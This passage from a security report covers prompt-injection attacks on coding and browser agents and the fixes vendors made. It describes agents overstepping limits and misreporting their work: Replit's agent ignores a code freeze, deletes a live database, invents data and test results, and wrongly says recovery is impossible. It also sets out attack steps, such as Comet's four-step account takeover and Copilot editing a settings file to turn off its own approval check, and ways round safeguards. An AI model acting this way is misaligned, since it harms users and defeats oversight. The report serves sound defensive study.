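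Willison says read-only mode removes one part of the trifecta, while Supabase says prompt injection remains its main concern even in that mode. Both can be true because the attacker can no longer receive the tokens in a ticket, but the agent may have another tool, such as a web browser, that can send them out.

Human approval would have stopped both attacks if the user had examined each call and refused the bad ones. But requiring approval rules out unattended work, and DevClass argues that checking every call becomes a burden for people who use agents intensively. Supabase recommends keeping approval on, but expects users to tire of it and warns that the dangerous part of a request may be off the screen. According to Visual Studio Code's *Secure development with AI in VS Code*, even the editor's manual setting does not ask about every action, and saved approvals can let calls through.

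For a job confined to one public repository, a token limited to that repository is the best of these remedies because it doesn't depend on the model's judgement or the user's attention. It helps less when the job requires both private data and text written by strangers.

### What GitHub and Supabase changed

In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced that its hosted connector would scan tool calls involving public repositories for credentials, such as access tokens and keys, and block them by default. It warned that the scan would not stop leaks of other data. The leak that Invariant Labs demonstrated included a salary, which is not a credential, so the scan would not have prevented it.

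In December, GitHub (2025) added an optional lockdown mode, which hides public-repository content from the agent if its author lacks permission to change the code. This would have stopped the demonstration, because the agent would have received an error instead of the stranger's issue. A similar filter was already under discussion when DevClass covered the attack, and the outlet called it crude because it would remove many useful contributions. GitHub says projects may need to turn lockdown mode off for agents that sort issues or detect spam. The December update also removes invisible text by default, but this would not have stopped the demonstration, because the text of Invariant Labs' issue was visible.

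Lockdown mode later had permission errors. Aikido lists a fault, fixed in version 1.0.3, that could cause the mode to misidentify who had permission to change the code. Docker's *CVE-2026-48529* describes a second fault, which affected servers shared by several users. The server kept using the first user's identity to determine what later users' agents could safely read. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-52644* lists version 1.1.2 as the fix.

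GitHub set tighter limits for agents it runs itself. According to *How GitHub's agentic security principles make our AI agents as secure as possible* (Zhade, 2025), the Copilot coding agent does not automatically receive files from outside the current repository, and it can propose changes but not commit them directly to the main version. It also ignores issue comments from people without write access. A firewall restricts its internet connections, but GitHub lets MCP traffic bypass the firewall for convenience. An owner who adds a connector with broad access could therefore reopen a route for data to leave.

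GitHub's *Under the hood* (March 2026) describes a system for running agents automatically, built on the assumption that they will misbehave. The agent can read from GitHub but holds no credentials, and it can only queue proposed changes. After it finishes, separate software checks the type, number and content of the changes before making them. GitHub planned further rules based on whether information came from a public or private repository and who had written it. Such rules would directly address Invariant Labs' attack, but GitHub had not yet introduced them more than nine months after the demonstration.

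Supabase had already added text around each query result warning the model not to follow embedded commands, and had experimented with classifiers. In September 2025 it wrote that these measures reduced the risk without eliminating it. It advised customers never to connect an agent to live production data, and to use development copies or anonymised data instead. This protects the real tokens, but it also prevents developers from asking the agent about today's support tickets, which is what the developer in the demonstration did.

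### Who is responsible

Invariant Labs argues that the fix belongs in the agent system. This makes technical sense because the agent application, here Claude Desktop or Cursor, has the user's request, the stranger's text and the list of tool calls together. It is therefore best placed to stop the agent from opening private files when the user asked about public bug reports. Its design also determines how easily users can turn off approval for tool calls.

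Connector makers still control the defaults. Supabase's documentation already recommended read-only access to a single project when General Analysis published its attack, but Willison thought the documentation should explain the danger of prompt injection much more explicitly. GitHub's lockdown mode can block this attack without any change to the model, but it also hinders ordinary work. Model makers can make successful injections rarer, but Claude 4 Opus, a new model with extensive safety training, still followed the instructions in the issue.

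The user granted the access, and heise online writes that the attack assumes "a certain recklessness". In its reply, Supabase says that many people who build software with AI work alone, directly on live databases, and have no security team to review their setup. That is a reason not to put most of the blame on the user, because a company that sells to such customers should expect them to accept its defaults.

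Zhade raises a related problem of attribution. When someone assigns an agent to an issue, the instructions may come from the person who filed the issue or the person who assigned the agent. GitHub's policy is to record both the user who started the work and the agent that did it. In an attack like Invariant Labs', that record would name the victim and the victim's agent, so an investigator would still need to find the issue that caused the leak.

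### Agents that review pull requests

Invariant Labs' attack could not begin until the owner asked about the issues. An attacker doesn't have to wait if the agent runs automatically when someone files an issue or a pull request. Cyber Security News' *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and GitHub Copilot Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* describes attacks on three such agents, which the researcher Aonan Guan reported in April 2026. Hostile text in pull request titles, issues and comments made agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub reveal access tokens and keys. These credentials were within reach because, according to GitHub's account of its own system, all parts of an automated job share one environment by default, and any program there can read them.

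*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, July 2026) describes an attack that doesn't need to give the agent a new instruction. A tool that fetches comments returns each one as a record, with the author's name in one field and the text in another. GitHub supplies the name, and the commenter controls only the text. In agent data injection, the attacker writes text that resembles the start of another record, with a false author. Ordinary software still reads one comment, but the model may treat it as two. The imitation doesn't have to be exact, because models also accept punctuation that ordinary software would reject.

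The researchers used this against Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. In one attack, a developer told the agent to apply only a fix recommended by the project's maintainer. A stranger had posted a comment that included a forged reply from a maintainer, and the agent ran the command in the forged reply. In another, the developer asked the agent to review a pull request and merge it if it was safe. The pull request's description contained a forged record of the agent fetching the code and receiving a harmless change. The agent accepted this record and merged the pull request without reading the real code, which was malicious. Anyone who later installed the software could receive the malicious code, which makes this a supply-chain compromise.

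All three products asked for approval first, but the reasoning they displayed relied on the forged information, so the action looked justified. A developer could have found the deception by reading the pull request themselves, but the agent's review was supposed to save them that work. Lockdown mode should stop the forged maintainer comment because it uses GitHub's own record of who wrote the text. It would also block any review of a stranger's pull request.

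Choi and colleagues measured success rates in simulated office, banking and travel tasks, not in pull request reviews. Against an agent using GPT-5.2 without added defences, 0.2% of 935 ordinary injections succeeded, compared with 49.1% of 108 data injections. A classifier designed to detect injected instructions detected none of the 108. A second model that checked whether actions matched the user's request flagged 14, but identified the real cause in only one. These checks fail because the agent is still doing the task the user requested, but with false information.

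Adding unpredictable codes to the names of data fields cut the attack's success rate to 28.7%, and the agent completed 83.3% of its normal tasks, down from 86.5%. Strict tracking of where each piece of data came from stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 36.5% of its tasks. The attacker has to know the format of the agent's data. For the forged review, the researchers had to extract that format from the models with jailbreaks, which may not always work. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports.

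## Browser agents: Comet, Claude for Chrome and ChatGPT Atlas

A browser agent reads web pages, clicks, types and moves between sites on its user's behalf. Perplexity, known for its AI search engine, released Comet, a browser with a built-in agent, in July 2025. In August Anthropic began testing Claude for Chrome, an extension to Google's browser that it later renamed Claude in Chrome. OpenAI released a browser, ChatGPT Atlas, in October. All three agents could act in accounts the user was already signed in to. Researchers got each of them to act against its user, and Anthropic also published figures on how often such attacks succeeded.

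### Why the browser's own protections do not help

Browsers enforce a rule called the same-origin policy, which stops code on one site from reading another site's pages. A hostile recipe site, for example, can't read the email open in the next tab.

The same-origin policy restricts the code that pages run, but an agent acts as the user. It can read a recipe site, open the user's mailbox and type into a third site, and to each site its requests look like ordinary ones from the user. The agent carries what it read on one site to the next in the model's context window, where the browser enforces no boundary. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, therefore describes the policy as effectively useless once an agent follows a page's instructions.

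Anthropic also warned in November 2025 that hostile text can sit in any page, advertisement or embedded document the agent loads, and that an attacker can exploit the agent's many actions, from filling in forms to downloading files. A signed-in browser meets all three conditions of Willison's lethal trifecta without the user connecting any extra tools.

### From a Reddit comment to a taken-over account

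In July 2025, Artem Chaikin, a security engineer at the browser company Brave, found the best-known flaw in Comet while comparing it with a similar, competing agent that Brave was building. When a user asked for a summary of a page, Comet passed part of the page to its model without separating the page's text from the user's request.

In Brave's demonstration, the attacker's instructions were in a comment on Reddit, a public discussion site. A spoiler tag, which covers text until a reader clicks on it, hid them from view. The user opened the discussion and pressed Comet's button for a summary, then did nothing more. The agent took four steps:

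1. It opened the user's Perplexity account page and read the email address there.
2. It went to a slightly altered form of Perplexity's web address, where the existing login did not apply, and requested a one-time password for that email address.
3. It opened Gmail, where the user was signed in, and read the password.
4. It replied to the attacker's comment with the email address and the password.

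The attacker could then use both to take over the Perplexity account. Chaikin and Sahib give no success rate, so the demonstration shows that the attack could work but not how reliably. The account itself was of modest value, but many services send login codes by email, and an agent that can read the mailbox can read those codes too.

The attack arrived through the comment, and the data left the same way. Blocking unfamiliar web addresses stops some other leaks but would not have stopped this one, because the user had chosen to visit Reddit and the agent leaked the data there.

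Brave reported the flaw to Perplexity on 25 July. Perplexity acknowledged it and made a first fix two days later, but Brave found the fix incomplete the next day. A test on 13 August suggested that a later fix worked, and Brave published its account on 20 August. Later testing showed that Perplexity still had not fully prevented this kind of attack, and Brave reported it again.

Several research groups found serious flaws in Comet between August and October, according to PPC Land, and attackers could hide instructions in nearly invisible text within images. Brave disclosed two more bugs in October. Willison could not tell from Brave's post whether the affected vendors had fixed them. He wrote that the ease of such attacks left him "deeply skeptical of the browser agents category as a whole".

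AI Central's *Open Sesame!* describes CometJacking, an attack on Perplexity's Comet that the security company LayerX disclosed in October 2025. Hostile instructions in a web address made Comet send out data from services the user had connected. Perplexity at first classified the report as having no security impact. In November, another disclosure revealed a component of Comet that gave system-level access to the user's computer without asking permission. Perplexity disabled the component after the disclosure was published, but did not announce the change.

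Chaikin and Sahib proposed four changes to browser agents:

- keep the user's request separate from page content when sending both to the model;
- check each proposed action independently against the request;
- require the user's confirmation for sensitive actions, such as sending an email;
- separate agent browsing from ordinary browsing, so that a request for a summary doesn't open the way to every signed-in account.

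Isolation is the most reliable of these defenses against the Reddit attack, because an agent without access to Gmail can't read the one-time password even if it follows the comment's instructions. But isolation prevents the agent from doing tasks that need both the open web and a private account.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI released their agents

Perplexity sold Comet as a replacement for a consumer's ordinary browser. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* announced a preview for only 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan and advised them to avoid financial, legal and medical sites. Users could grant or withdraw access to each site, and Claude asked before publishing anything, making a purchase or sharing personal data. Anthropic blocked some categories of site entirely, including financial services. It opened the extension to all Max subscribers on 24 November and to the Pro, Team and Enterprise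 plans on 18 December.

The August announcement included the results of attacks on the product. In one, an email made to look as if it came from the user's employer contained a request to delete messages for "mailbox hygiene", and Claude deleted the user's emails without asking the user. After Anthropic added new defences, Claude identified the same email as a probable phishing attempt and deleted nothing.

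OpenAI's earlier ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, browsed from a virtual computer on OpenAI's servers, where users signed in to sites when a task required it. Atlas moved the agent into the browser that held the user's logins. To limit the danger, OpenAI offered a logged-out mode, in which the agent works without the user's accounts, and a Watch Mode meant to keep users attentive while the agent works on sensitive sites. Fortune (2025) reported that users demonstrated attacks on Atlas within days of its release. In one, a button on a web page secretly copied the attacker's text to the clipboard when the agent clicked it.

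In *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, Sahib writes that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations in Atlas. He does not list them there, but logged-out mode and confirmation requests resemble proposals Brave had made two months earlier.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (22 December 2025) explains how the company searched for new attacks. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, to train a language model to attack the browser agent. The attacking model proposes a hostile text, and a simulator runs the agent against it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacking model uses this record to revise the text, and repeats the process several times before choosing a final version. Outsiders can't see the agent's full reasoning, so OpenAI expects its own attacker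 to find weaknesses before they do.

One attack found this way began with an email planted in the user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the planted email and sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation instead. OpenAI says its attacker can steer an agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps. The company trained a new version of the agent against the attacks it had found and released it to all Atlas users. Its post contains no attack success rate for the old or the new version, so readers can't judge how much the update helped.

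OpenAI also wrote that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, "is unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It said that it aims to make attacks harder and more expensive, but that the nature of the problem makes firm guarantees difficult. It advised users to work logged out where possible, read confirmation requests carefully, and give narrow instructions instead of asking the agent to review their email and do whatever is needed. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, reported that outside experts called the risks "a feature not a bug".

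In July 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire Atlas on 9 August, less than ten months after launch, and move the browser's main functions to the ChatGPT desktop application and a Chrome extension. According to BGR's *OpenAI Has Already Discontinued Its Controversial ChatGPT Atlas Browser*, OpenAI explained that persuading people to change browsers had proved harder than adding features to the ones they already used. The security problem remains because the agent is still available outside Atlas.

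### Anthropic's browser tests

Anthropic published attack success rates from three main rounds of browser testing between August 2025 and July 2026.

| Date | Design | Model | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 123 cases covering 29 scenarios | Preview version of Claude for Chrome | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Adaptive attacker, 100 attempts per environment | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
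| July 2026 | 129 environments, ten attempts each | Opus 4.8, with thinking | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| July 2026 | The same | Opus 5, with thinking | 3.70% | 0% |

In August 2025 Anthropic tested the extension in an experimental "autonomous mode", where Claude asked for fewer confirmations. A separate set of tests covered four types of browser-specific attack, such as instructions in invisible form fields or tab titles. New defences reduced the attacks' success rate on that set from 35.7% to 0%, but the overall rate was still 11.2%. Willison called the 11.2% rate "still a catastrophic failure rate" and could not see how releasing such a product would be a good idea without completely reliable protection.

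The November attacker was a program that tried and combined techniques already known to work. Anthropic measured the share of attacks that succeeded, counting only those the model encountered. For Opus 4.5, the original safeguards reduced this rate only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while the improved ones reduced it to 1.4%. The improved safeguards also reduced the rate for the older Sonnet 4 from 13.8% to 2.0%, so they made more difference than the choice of model. Anthropic said that a rate of about 1% was still a meaningful risk and that no browser agent was immune.

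Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the July 2026 test, which used 129 simulated environments that Anthropic kept out of training. Professional red-teamers supplied the attacks. Anthropic chose the environments so that the agent always saw the hostile text, and a program in each environment checked whether the attack had worked. The models ran in Claude Cowork, a product that can use the same browser connection as the extension. "Thinking" means the model writes out its reasoning before it acts.

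Attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in 31.5% of attempts, but at least one of the ten attempts succeeded in 81 of the 129 environments (63%). The second figure better reflects the risk from an attacker who can keep trying. For Opus 5, it was 11 environments (9%). Thinking made Opus 4.8 more vulnerable. Without it, 17.8% of attempts succeeded. Newer models did not always do better. Attacks succeeded in 29.7% of attempts against Mythos 5, which Anthropic rates above Opus 5 at cyber tasks, but in only 0.93% against Sonnet 5.

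### The two layers of auto mode

The July test used the safeguards of auto mode, a setting that Claude Code also uses. Auto mode checks incoming text and outgoing actions.

Anthropic uses detectors called probes to inspect each tool result before Claude acts on it. When a probe finds a likely injection, the software warns Claude to treat the content with suspicion and, if necessary, check with the user. A classifier also compares what Claude is about to do, such as opening a new site or entering text, with the user's original request, and blocks actions that do not match. In the Reddit attack on Comet, a probe could have flagged the comment, and the classifier could have blocked the visit to Gmail because the user had asked for a summary.

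Anthropic says that an attack must defeat both layers independently. If each layer missed one attack in ten and the misses were unrelated, only one attack in a hundred would pass both. But the same attack can be hard for both layers to catch, as Choi and colleagues' forged data was for similar checks.

In May 2026, Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 in 129 browser environments with similar safeguards then in use. VentureBeat reports that 0.5% of attacks succeeded with these and thinking enabled, compared with 31.5% without safeguards. Auto mode reduced the rate to 0.08%, or one successful attempt out of 1,290.

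VentureBeat points out that developers who use the model through Anthropic's API don't get the product's safeguards. Unless they build their own defences, the figure without safeguards is the relevant one for them. That figure doesn't reflect the conditions Cowork customers face, because Cowork always runs the probes, even when auto mode is off.

Auto mode also changed the user's part in the defence. In August 2025 Anthropic listed permissions and confirmations as its first line of defence. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* later announced the extension's general release on paid plans. By then, Claude automatically approved actions it judged safe, although users could switch this off. Anthropic's safety guide describes automatic approval as the default in the Cowork side panel. A good classifier may protect users better than approval prompts they are tired of reading,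 but fewer users will be watching when the classifier fails.

### Why the figures do not form one series

The tests in the table measured different things, so their results can't be read as a trend, even though attacks appear to become rarer during 2025, then far more common, then almost impossible. Anthropic changed the attacks, the environments, the number of attempts and the product around the model, and it did not always count success in the same way.

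Anthropic's general-release announcement shows how much this matters. In November 2025, the attack success rate against Opus 4.5 with the improved safeguards was 1.4%. On Anthropic's newer test, which used stronger attacks from professional red-teamers, the rate against Opus 4.5 with the strongest safeguards of that month was 16.7%, about twelve times as high. The attacks may not explain the whole difference, because Anthropic also ran the model with thinking this time and replaced the grading system, which was no longer available. Anthropic retired the older test after attacks on Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5 had all stopped succeeding, even without the probes and classifier.

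Comparisons within one test are more reliable. Under the July conditions, Opus 5 resisted attacks far better than Opus 4.8, and auto mode stopped nearly everything that got past either model. In the general-release figures, 0.3% of attacks succeeded against Fable 5 with the full safeguards. Anthropic checked those successes by hand and described them all as low severity.

A result of 0% also has a margin of error. With no successes in n independent trials, statisticians commonly put the upper limit of the true rate at about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 1,290 attempts that is 0.23%, but the ten attempts in each environment are not independent. If each of the 129 environments counts as one trial, attacks could still succeed in up to about 2.3% of similar environments. Both limits apply only to attacks of the kind Anthropic tested.

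Anthropic ran all of these tests on its own products. It chose the environments, decided what counted as a success and knew which attacks its safeguards were trained to detect. It argues that its tests are harsher than real attacks, because a real attacker doesn't know the target's set-up and risks discovery with each attempt. But anyone with a paid plan can install Claude in Chrome and practise an attack on their own account. A live bounty programme, in which outsiders would attack Opus 5 for rewards, was still in preparation when Anthropic published the system card.

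In the spring of 2026, VentureBeat found no browser figure from OpenAI, Google or Meta comparable to Anthropic's 31.5%. That figure looks alarming largely because Anthropic's competitors had published nothing to compare it with.

### Has anyone solved browser injection?

The Decoder covered the July results under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, but added that the 0% holds only with auto mode on. Anthropic makes a weaker claim, calling prompt injection "a moving target" in its general-release announcement.

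Researchers continued to report successful attacks on browser agents. In June 2026, LayerX made six AI browsers and extensions, including Atlas and Comet, leak login details (Mascellino, 2026, *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*). OpenAI fixed the flaw and Perplexity closed the report. Anthropic issued a patch, but LayerX says the patch failed.

The largest set of problems came from the security company Zenity, which presented more than 20 in five companies' products at the Black Hat conference in August 2026. Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning* describes an attack on Atlas that began when the researchers asked the agent to sign up for a newsletter. Hidden text on the newsletter's page sent the agent to the user's WhatsApp account, where it messaged every contact asking them to sign up too, so the attack could spread from one user to the next.

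In another Zenity experiment, Atlas put a tablet in the user's Amazon basket, but OpenAI's safeguards stopped it from buying the tablet. The researchers then had Atlas ask Rufus, Amazon's own shopping assistant, to complete the purchase. The safeguards didn't block this request, and Rufus completed the purchase.

SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* describes attacks on the other products. The Claude extension sent phishing emails and could log in to accounts by waiting for one-time codes in the mailbox, much as Comet had done a year earlier. Comet took over a whole computer after reading a hostile calendar invitation, a flaw Perplexity has since fixed. Google's Gemini agent in Chrome deleted servers the user rented from Amazon. Google patched everything Zenity reported, while the other companies said they could not reproduce some of the flaws, already knew of them or did not consider them worth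 fixing.

SC Media reports that Chrome did best, while Gulf News reports that the researchers considered Atlas the best protected. These accounts conflict, though the products may have done well against different attacks.

Zenity's study does not refute Anthropic's July figures, because at least part of the work concerned older systems. Zenity reported its findings to OpenAI in January 2026, and OpenAI replied that it had strengthened Atlas since then. Still, the study shows that skilled outsiders could defeat products with several layers of protection. That is a reason to wait for outside tests of Opus 5 with auto mode before calling the problem solved.

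Other attacks target parts of the system that Anthropic did not measure. A malicious browser extension, for example, can try to control the agent directly. In May 2026 LayerX disclosed ClaudeBleed, a flaw that let an extension with no permissions give Claude commands, because Claude's extension did not check where they came from. The commands could make Claude share a private file from Google Drive and delete the evidence. AI Central reports that Anthropic released a patch that added permission prompts, and that LayerX bypassed them within three hours by forcing Claude's extension into a mode where it acts without asking.

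A related flaw appeared in July. According to Constantin (2026) in *AI agent security*, Manifold Security found that another extension could fake a user's click and start one of nine tasks built into Claude for Chrome. Some of these tasks read the user's email, documents or calendar. The attack needs no hostile text on a web page, so a probe that scans pages would not detect it. The classifier might also miss it, because the action matches what appears to be the user's request. Better resistance to prompt injection would not remove the flaw, but Anthropic could fix it with ordinary code that checks whether a click is real.

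In September, Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* that malicious extensions could manipulate the agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon, as well as Claude in Chrome. The victim must first install the extension, so these attacks are supply-chain compromises that end with an agent misusing its access. Anthropic used its 129 environments to test hostile content in pages, so its 0% result does not cover hostile software in the browser itself.

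## Coding agents that run commands: rewritten settings and Replit's deleted database

A coding agent edits a programmer's files and runs commands on their computer, usually with the programmer's own permissions. A command can install software, delete a folder or send files to a stranger, so many products ask the user before running one. In the summer of 2025, researchers showed that hostile text could make two popular products, GitHub Copilot and Cursor, skip this approval step by rewriting a settings file. In July, an agent from Replit, whose service builds and hosts applications from requests in ordinary language, deleted a customer's live database with no attacker involved. The customer had only his written instructions to hold the agent back.

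### How an edited file switched off Copilot's approval check

Johann Rehberger, who writes the blog Embrace The Red, found the Copilot flaw (CVE-2025-53773) in Microsoft's Visual Studio Code. According to his post *GitHub Copilot*, the agent could create and change files in the project folder without asking, and it saved each change to disk immediately instead of showing it for review first.

This exemption seems reasonable because editing project files is the agent's job, but it also let the agent change some of Visual Studio Code's own settings, which the editor reads from a file in the project folder. One of those settings turned off all of Copilot's requests for confirmation, so the agent could remove the need to ask by editing that file. The setting was experimental, but the ordinary version of the editor included it.

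The attack had four steps:

1. The developer asks Copilot to work with material that contains hostile text, such as a source file, a web page or a GitHub issue.
2. Copilot follows the text and adds the setting to the project's settings file. The editor treats this as an ordinary edit and asks nothing.
3. The setting takes effect immediately, and Copilot stops asking for confirmation.
4. Copilot runs the attacker's command with the developer's permissions.

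Security engineers call this result remote code execution, because an outsider chooses what runs on someone else's computer. Rehberger's first demonstration only opened the calculator. In another, Copilot downloaded malware that put the computer under the control of a remote server. He also hid the instructions in invisible characters. This worked several times but was unreliable, because models often refused such text and the editor marked it. He warned that the attack could spread like a virus if the attacker's command planted the same text in the developer's other projects.

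Rehberger reported the flaw on 29 June 2025. Microsoft replied that it was already tracking the problem, and fixed it in its August updates. Two other researchers, Markus Vervier of Persistent Security and Ari Marzouk, had found it independently. The ratings in MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025), the official record, give the flaw a severity of 7.8 out of 10, which would be higher if the attack didn't require the developer to take part. On 13 August CISA recorded no exploitation. GCVE's *CVE-2025-53773* lists versions of Visual Studio 2022 before 17.14.12 as affected, although Rehberger demonstrated the attack in Visual Studio Code, a separate Microsoft program.

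### Cursor ran the command before the user could refuse

Cursor's flaw (CVE-2025-54135) involved a different setting. Cursor keeps a file that lists the MCP tool servers it should start on the user's computer, with a command for each. It ran the command in any new entry as soon as the entry appeared, without asking for confirmation.

Aim Labs, which had found EchoLeak, demonstrated the attack through Slack, a workplace messaging service. *When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells* (Abu, 2025) describes a user who has connected Cursor to Slack and asks for a summary of recent messages. The agent reads a message that an attacker has posted in a public channel and suggests an addition to the list of tool servers. Cursor shows the user the suggestion but has already saved it to disk, so its command runs even if the user rejects the edit. In the demonstration, the command created an empty file.

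The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-54135* (2025), describes a narrower gap, in which Cursor required approval to change an existing settings file of this type but not to create one. On that account, a project that already had the file was safe. But in Abu's demonstration, the user had already added Slack through Cursor's menus, so the file probably existed before the attack.

Aim Labs reported the flaw on 7 July 2025, and Cursor corrected its code the next day. Cursor released the fix in version 1.3 on 29 July, according to The Hacker News (2025), but MITRE lists 1.3.9 as the first safe version. The flaw had a severity score of 8.6. CISA had recorded no exploitation as of 5 August.

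Cursor then protected its settings files, but the agent could still reach a protected file by spelling its name with different capitals. Geordie AI's *Technical Advisory* describes a check that treated capital and small letters as different, although the file systems on many computers treat them as the same. Cursor fixed this in version 1.7.

Cursor's command-line tool had a related flaw that required no prompt injection, so it was closer to a supply-chain compromise. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-64109* (2025), an attacker could include a list of tool servers in a public project. When a victim copied the project and opened it with the tool, the attacker's command ran without a warning.

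### More than 30 flaws in coding tools

In December 2025, The Hacker News (2025) reported that Marzouk had found more than 30 flaws in AI coding tools over six months, and that 24 of the flaws had received CVE numbers. He named the collection IDEsaster, after IDEs, which are programming editors with built-in tools. Every IDE he tested was vulnerable to at least one attack.

Marzouk's attacks used features that code editors had offered for years. The editors' makers considered these features safe because, before agents, a person decided when to use them.

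| What the agent wrote | What the editor then did | Products named |
|---|---|---|
| A data file that referred to a format description at the attacker's address | Fetched the address, which contained stolen data | Cursor, Roo Code, JetBrains Junie, GitHub Copilot, Kiro, Claude Code |
| A setting that named a helper program | Ran the attacker's file as the helper | GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Roo Code, Zed, Claude Code |
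| A workspace file that overrode other settings | Ran the attacker's code | GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Roo Code |

The first attack works much like the image in EchoLeak, since the program that displays the agent's output also sends out the data. The other two require that the agent can change files in the project folder without approval, which The Hacker News describes as the default. Anthropic addressed the Claude Code cases with a security warning.

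The total of 30 counts the same attack separately for each product, so it reflects how many companies made similar mistakes more than how many kinds of mistake exist. One working attack was enough to list a product, so the fact that every product failed doesn't show how often attacks succeed. Still, companies that had apparently designed their products separately gave their agents the same dangerous exemption.

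One entry on Marzouk's list was a bypass of Microsoft's fix for the original Copilot flaw. He announced it in a November post, reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2025-53773*, and said Microsoft had issued another fix (CVE-2025-64660). The bypass used the workspace file in the last row of the table. A fix that protects one file can leave another equally powerful file exposed, and Rehberger had already warned Microsoft about several such files.

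Running two agents on one computer recreates the same problem. Willison (2025) observed in *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation* that by September 2025, well-designed agents could no longer change their own settings. But Rehberger showed that one agent could change another's. For example, hostile text could make Copilot loosen the restrictions on Claude Code, and neither company's protection for its own files would prevent this.

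Other researchers found flaws of this type that are not in Marzouk's collection. The Hacker News mentions one in OpenAI's Codex, which ran commands from a project's settings files at startup, and another in Google's Antigravity that could be used to plant code that ran each time the program opened. *Wrap Up*, Embrace The Red's list of Rehberger's August 2025 findings, includes code-execution flaws in Amazon Q Developer and Amazon's Kiro.

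### Replit's agent deletes a live database

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for people who build software businesses. In July 2025 he was using Replit to build an application around a database of business contacts, and he posted about his progress on social media. AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), a copy of a report by The Register, follows his posts. On 17 July he called Replit the most addictive app he had used since childhood. The next day he complained that it had covered up faults with invented data and false test reports, and then that it had deleted his database.

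Lemkin had told the agent to freeze the code, meaning it should change nothing without his permission. Software teams usually enforce a freeze by removing people's ability to release changes. Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction in the model's context window, so it did not remove the agent's ability to make changes.

The application's test and live versions also used the same database, so a command that would have been harmless on test data destroyed live records. SaaStr admits that its team had never imagined the two shared a database.

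The agent later attributed the deletion to panic after database queries came back empty. This explanation is weak evidence of the cause, because a model generates explanations of its past actions the same way it generates any other text, and Lemkin was pressing it for an admission. The log of its tool calls would be better evidence of what happened before the deletion.

The agent also wrote that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, was impossible. On 19 July Lemkin reported that the rollback had worked. According to Replit documentation quoted in The Stack, a rollback includes database changes. SaaStr believes the agent had no access to that documentation. If so, the agent could have guessed that a rollback was impossible, without trying to hide the deletion.

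Lemkin's own posts, the closest source, leave little doubt that a rollback restored the database, but other reports of the recovery conflict. Fortune (2025) writes that Lemkin recovered the data manually. Fast Company, quoted in Universidad de Alicante's *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, credits Replit with the recovery. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes the deletion as happening without rollback.

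### What Replit confirmed and changed

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded on X on 20 July. NDTV reproduces part of his post and summarises the rest. He confirmed the central event but not every detail of Lemkin's account.

| | Lemkin and SaaStr reported | Masad's response, as the press reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The agent deleted 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles | Confirmed that the agent deleted production data; gave no number |
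| Freeze | The agent ignored repeated instructions | Acknowledged the "code freeze" complaint |
| Recovery | The agent called a rollback impossible, but it worked | Said that backups existed and one click could restore them |
| False reports | The agent invented data and test results | Did not address them |

Even in Lemkin's version, it is unclear whether his well-known eleven warnings were about the freeze or about creating fictional data. SaaStr writes that he gave eleven warnings in capital letters about the freeze. The Register quotes the same number from a video in which he also described the agent creating a database of 4,000 fictional people.

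Masad called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that it should never have been possible. He offered Lemkin a refund and promised an investigation. Replit began giving each application separate development and production databases, and planned a mode in which users could discuss changes without the agent making any. According to SaaStr, Replit also extended its rollback system and gave the agent access to its internal documentation.

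Separate databases address the cause of the loss. The planning mode helps only while the user stays in it, and SaaStr doubted that it would enforce a freeze. Lemkin had reason to doubt this, because on 20 July the agent broke his freeze again, seconds after he posted that no one could enforce one in such a product.

Better documentation should make false statements about recovery less common, but users in an emergency still need a way to check them. Lemkin told Fortune that knowing more about AI would not have prevented what happened, but that he would have challenged the agent's claims about his database instead of relying on them.

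### Why people stop checking

An approval check works only if a person notices the rare bad request among many good ones. Suppose an agent asks permission 100 times a day and one request in 2,000 is harmful. The user will approve harmless requests for about 20 working days before a harmful one arrives, and reading them carefully will only have slowed the work. By then, most people would read less closely and be tempted by a setting that stops the agent from asking.

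The evidence for this from actual users is mostly informal. Invariant Labs and Supabase both expect users to tire of approval requests, which supports the general pattern, but neither gives figures on how quickly attention declines.

Lemkin's case shows how long use can lead an attentive person to keep working with an agent despite warning signs. According to SaaStr, he worked for more than 100 hours in nine days. He noticed invented data and false reports before the deletion but carried on. He had also run up more than $600 in extra charges within a few days and wrote that he was not even mad about it. After the deletion, he resumed work within a day. He had invested time and money in the project and would have lost both by stopping.

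In a long session, users also rely more on the agent's summaries and test results, because they can't reread nine days of changes before approving the next one. If the agent has invented a test result, even a careful user may approve the next step because of it.

Product makers have tried to ask users for approval less often, which is probably why they exempted files in the project folder. The exemption removed many interruptions, but it also covered the settings files. Rehberger would have required approval for every file change. That would have prevented the Copilot attack if the user read each change, but it would also have added to the requests that users learn to accept.

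### Sandboxes and separate databases

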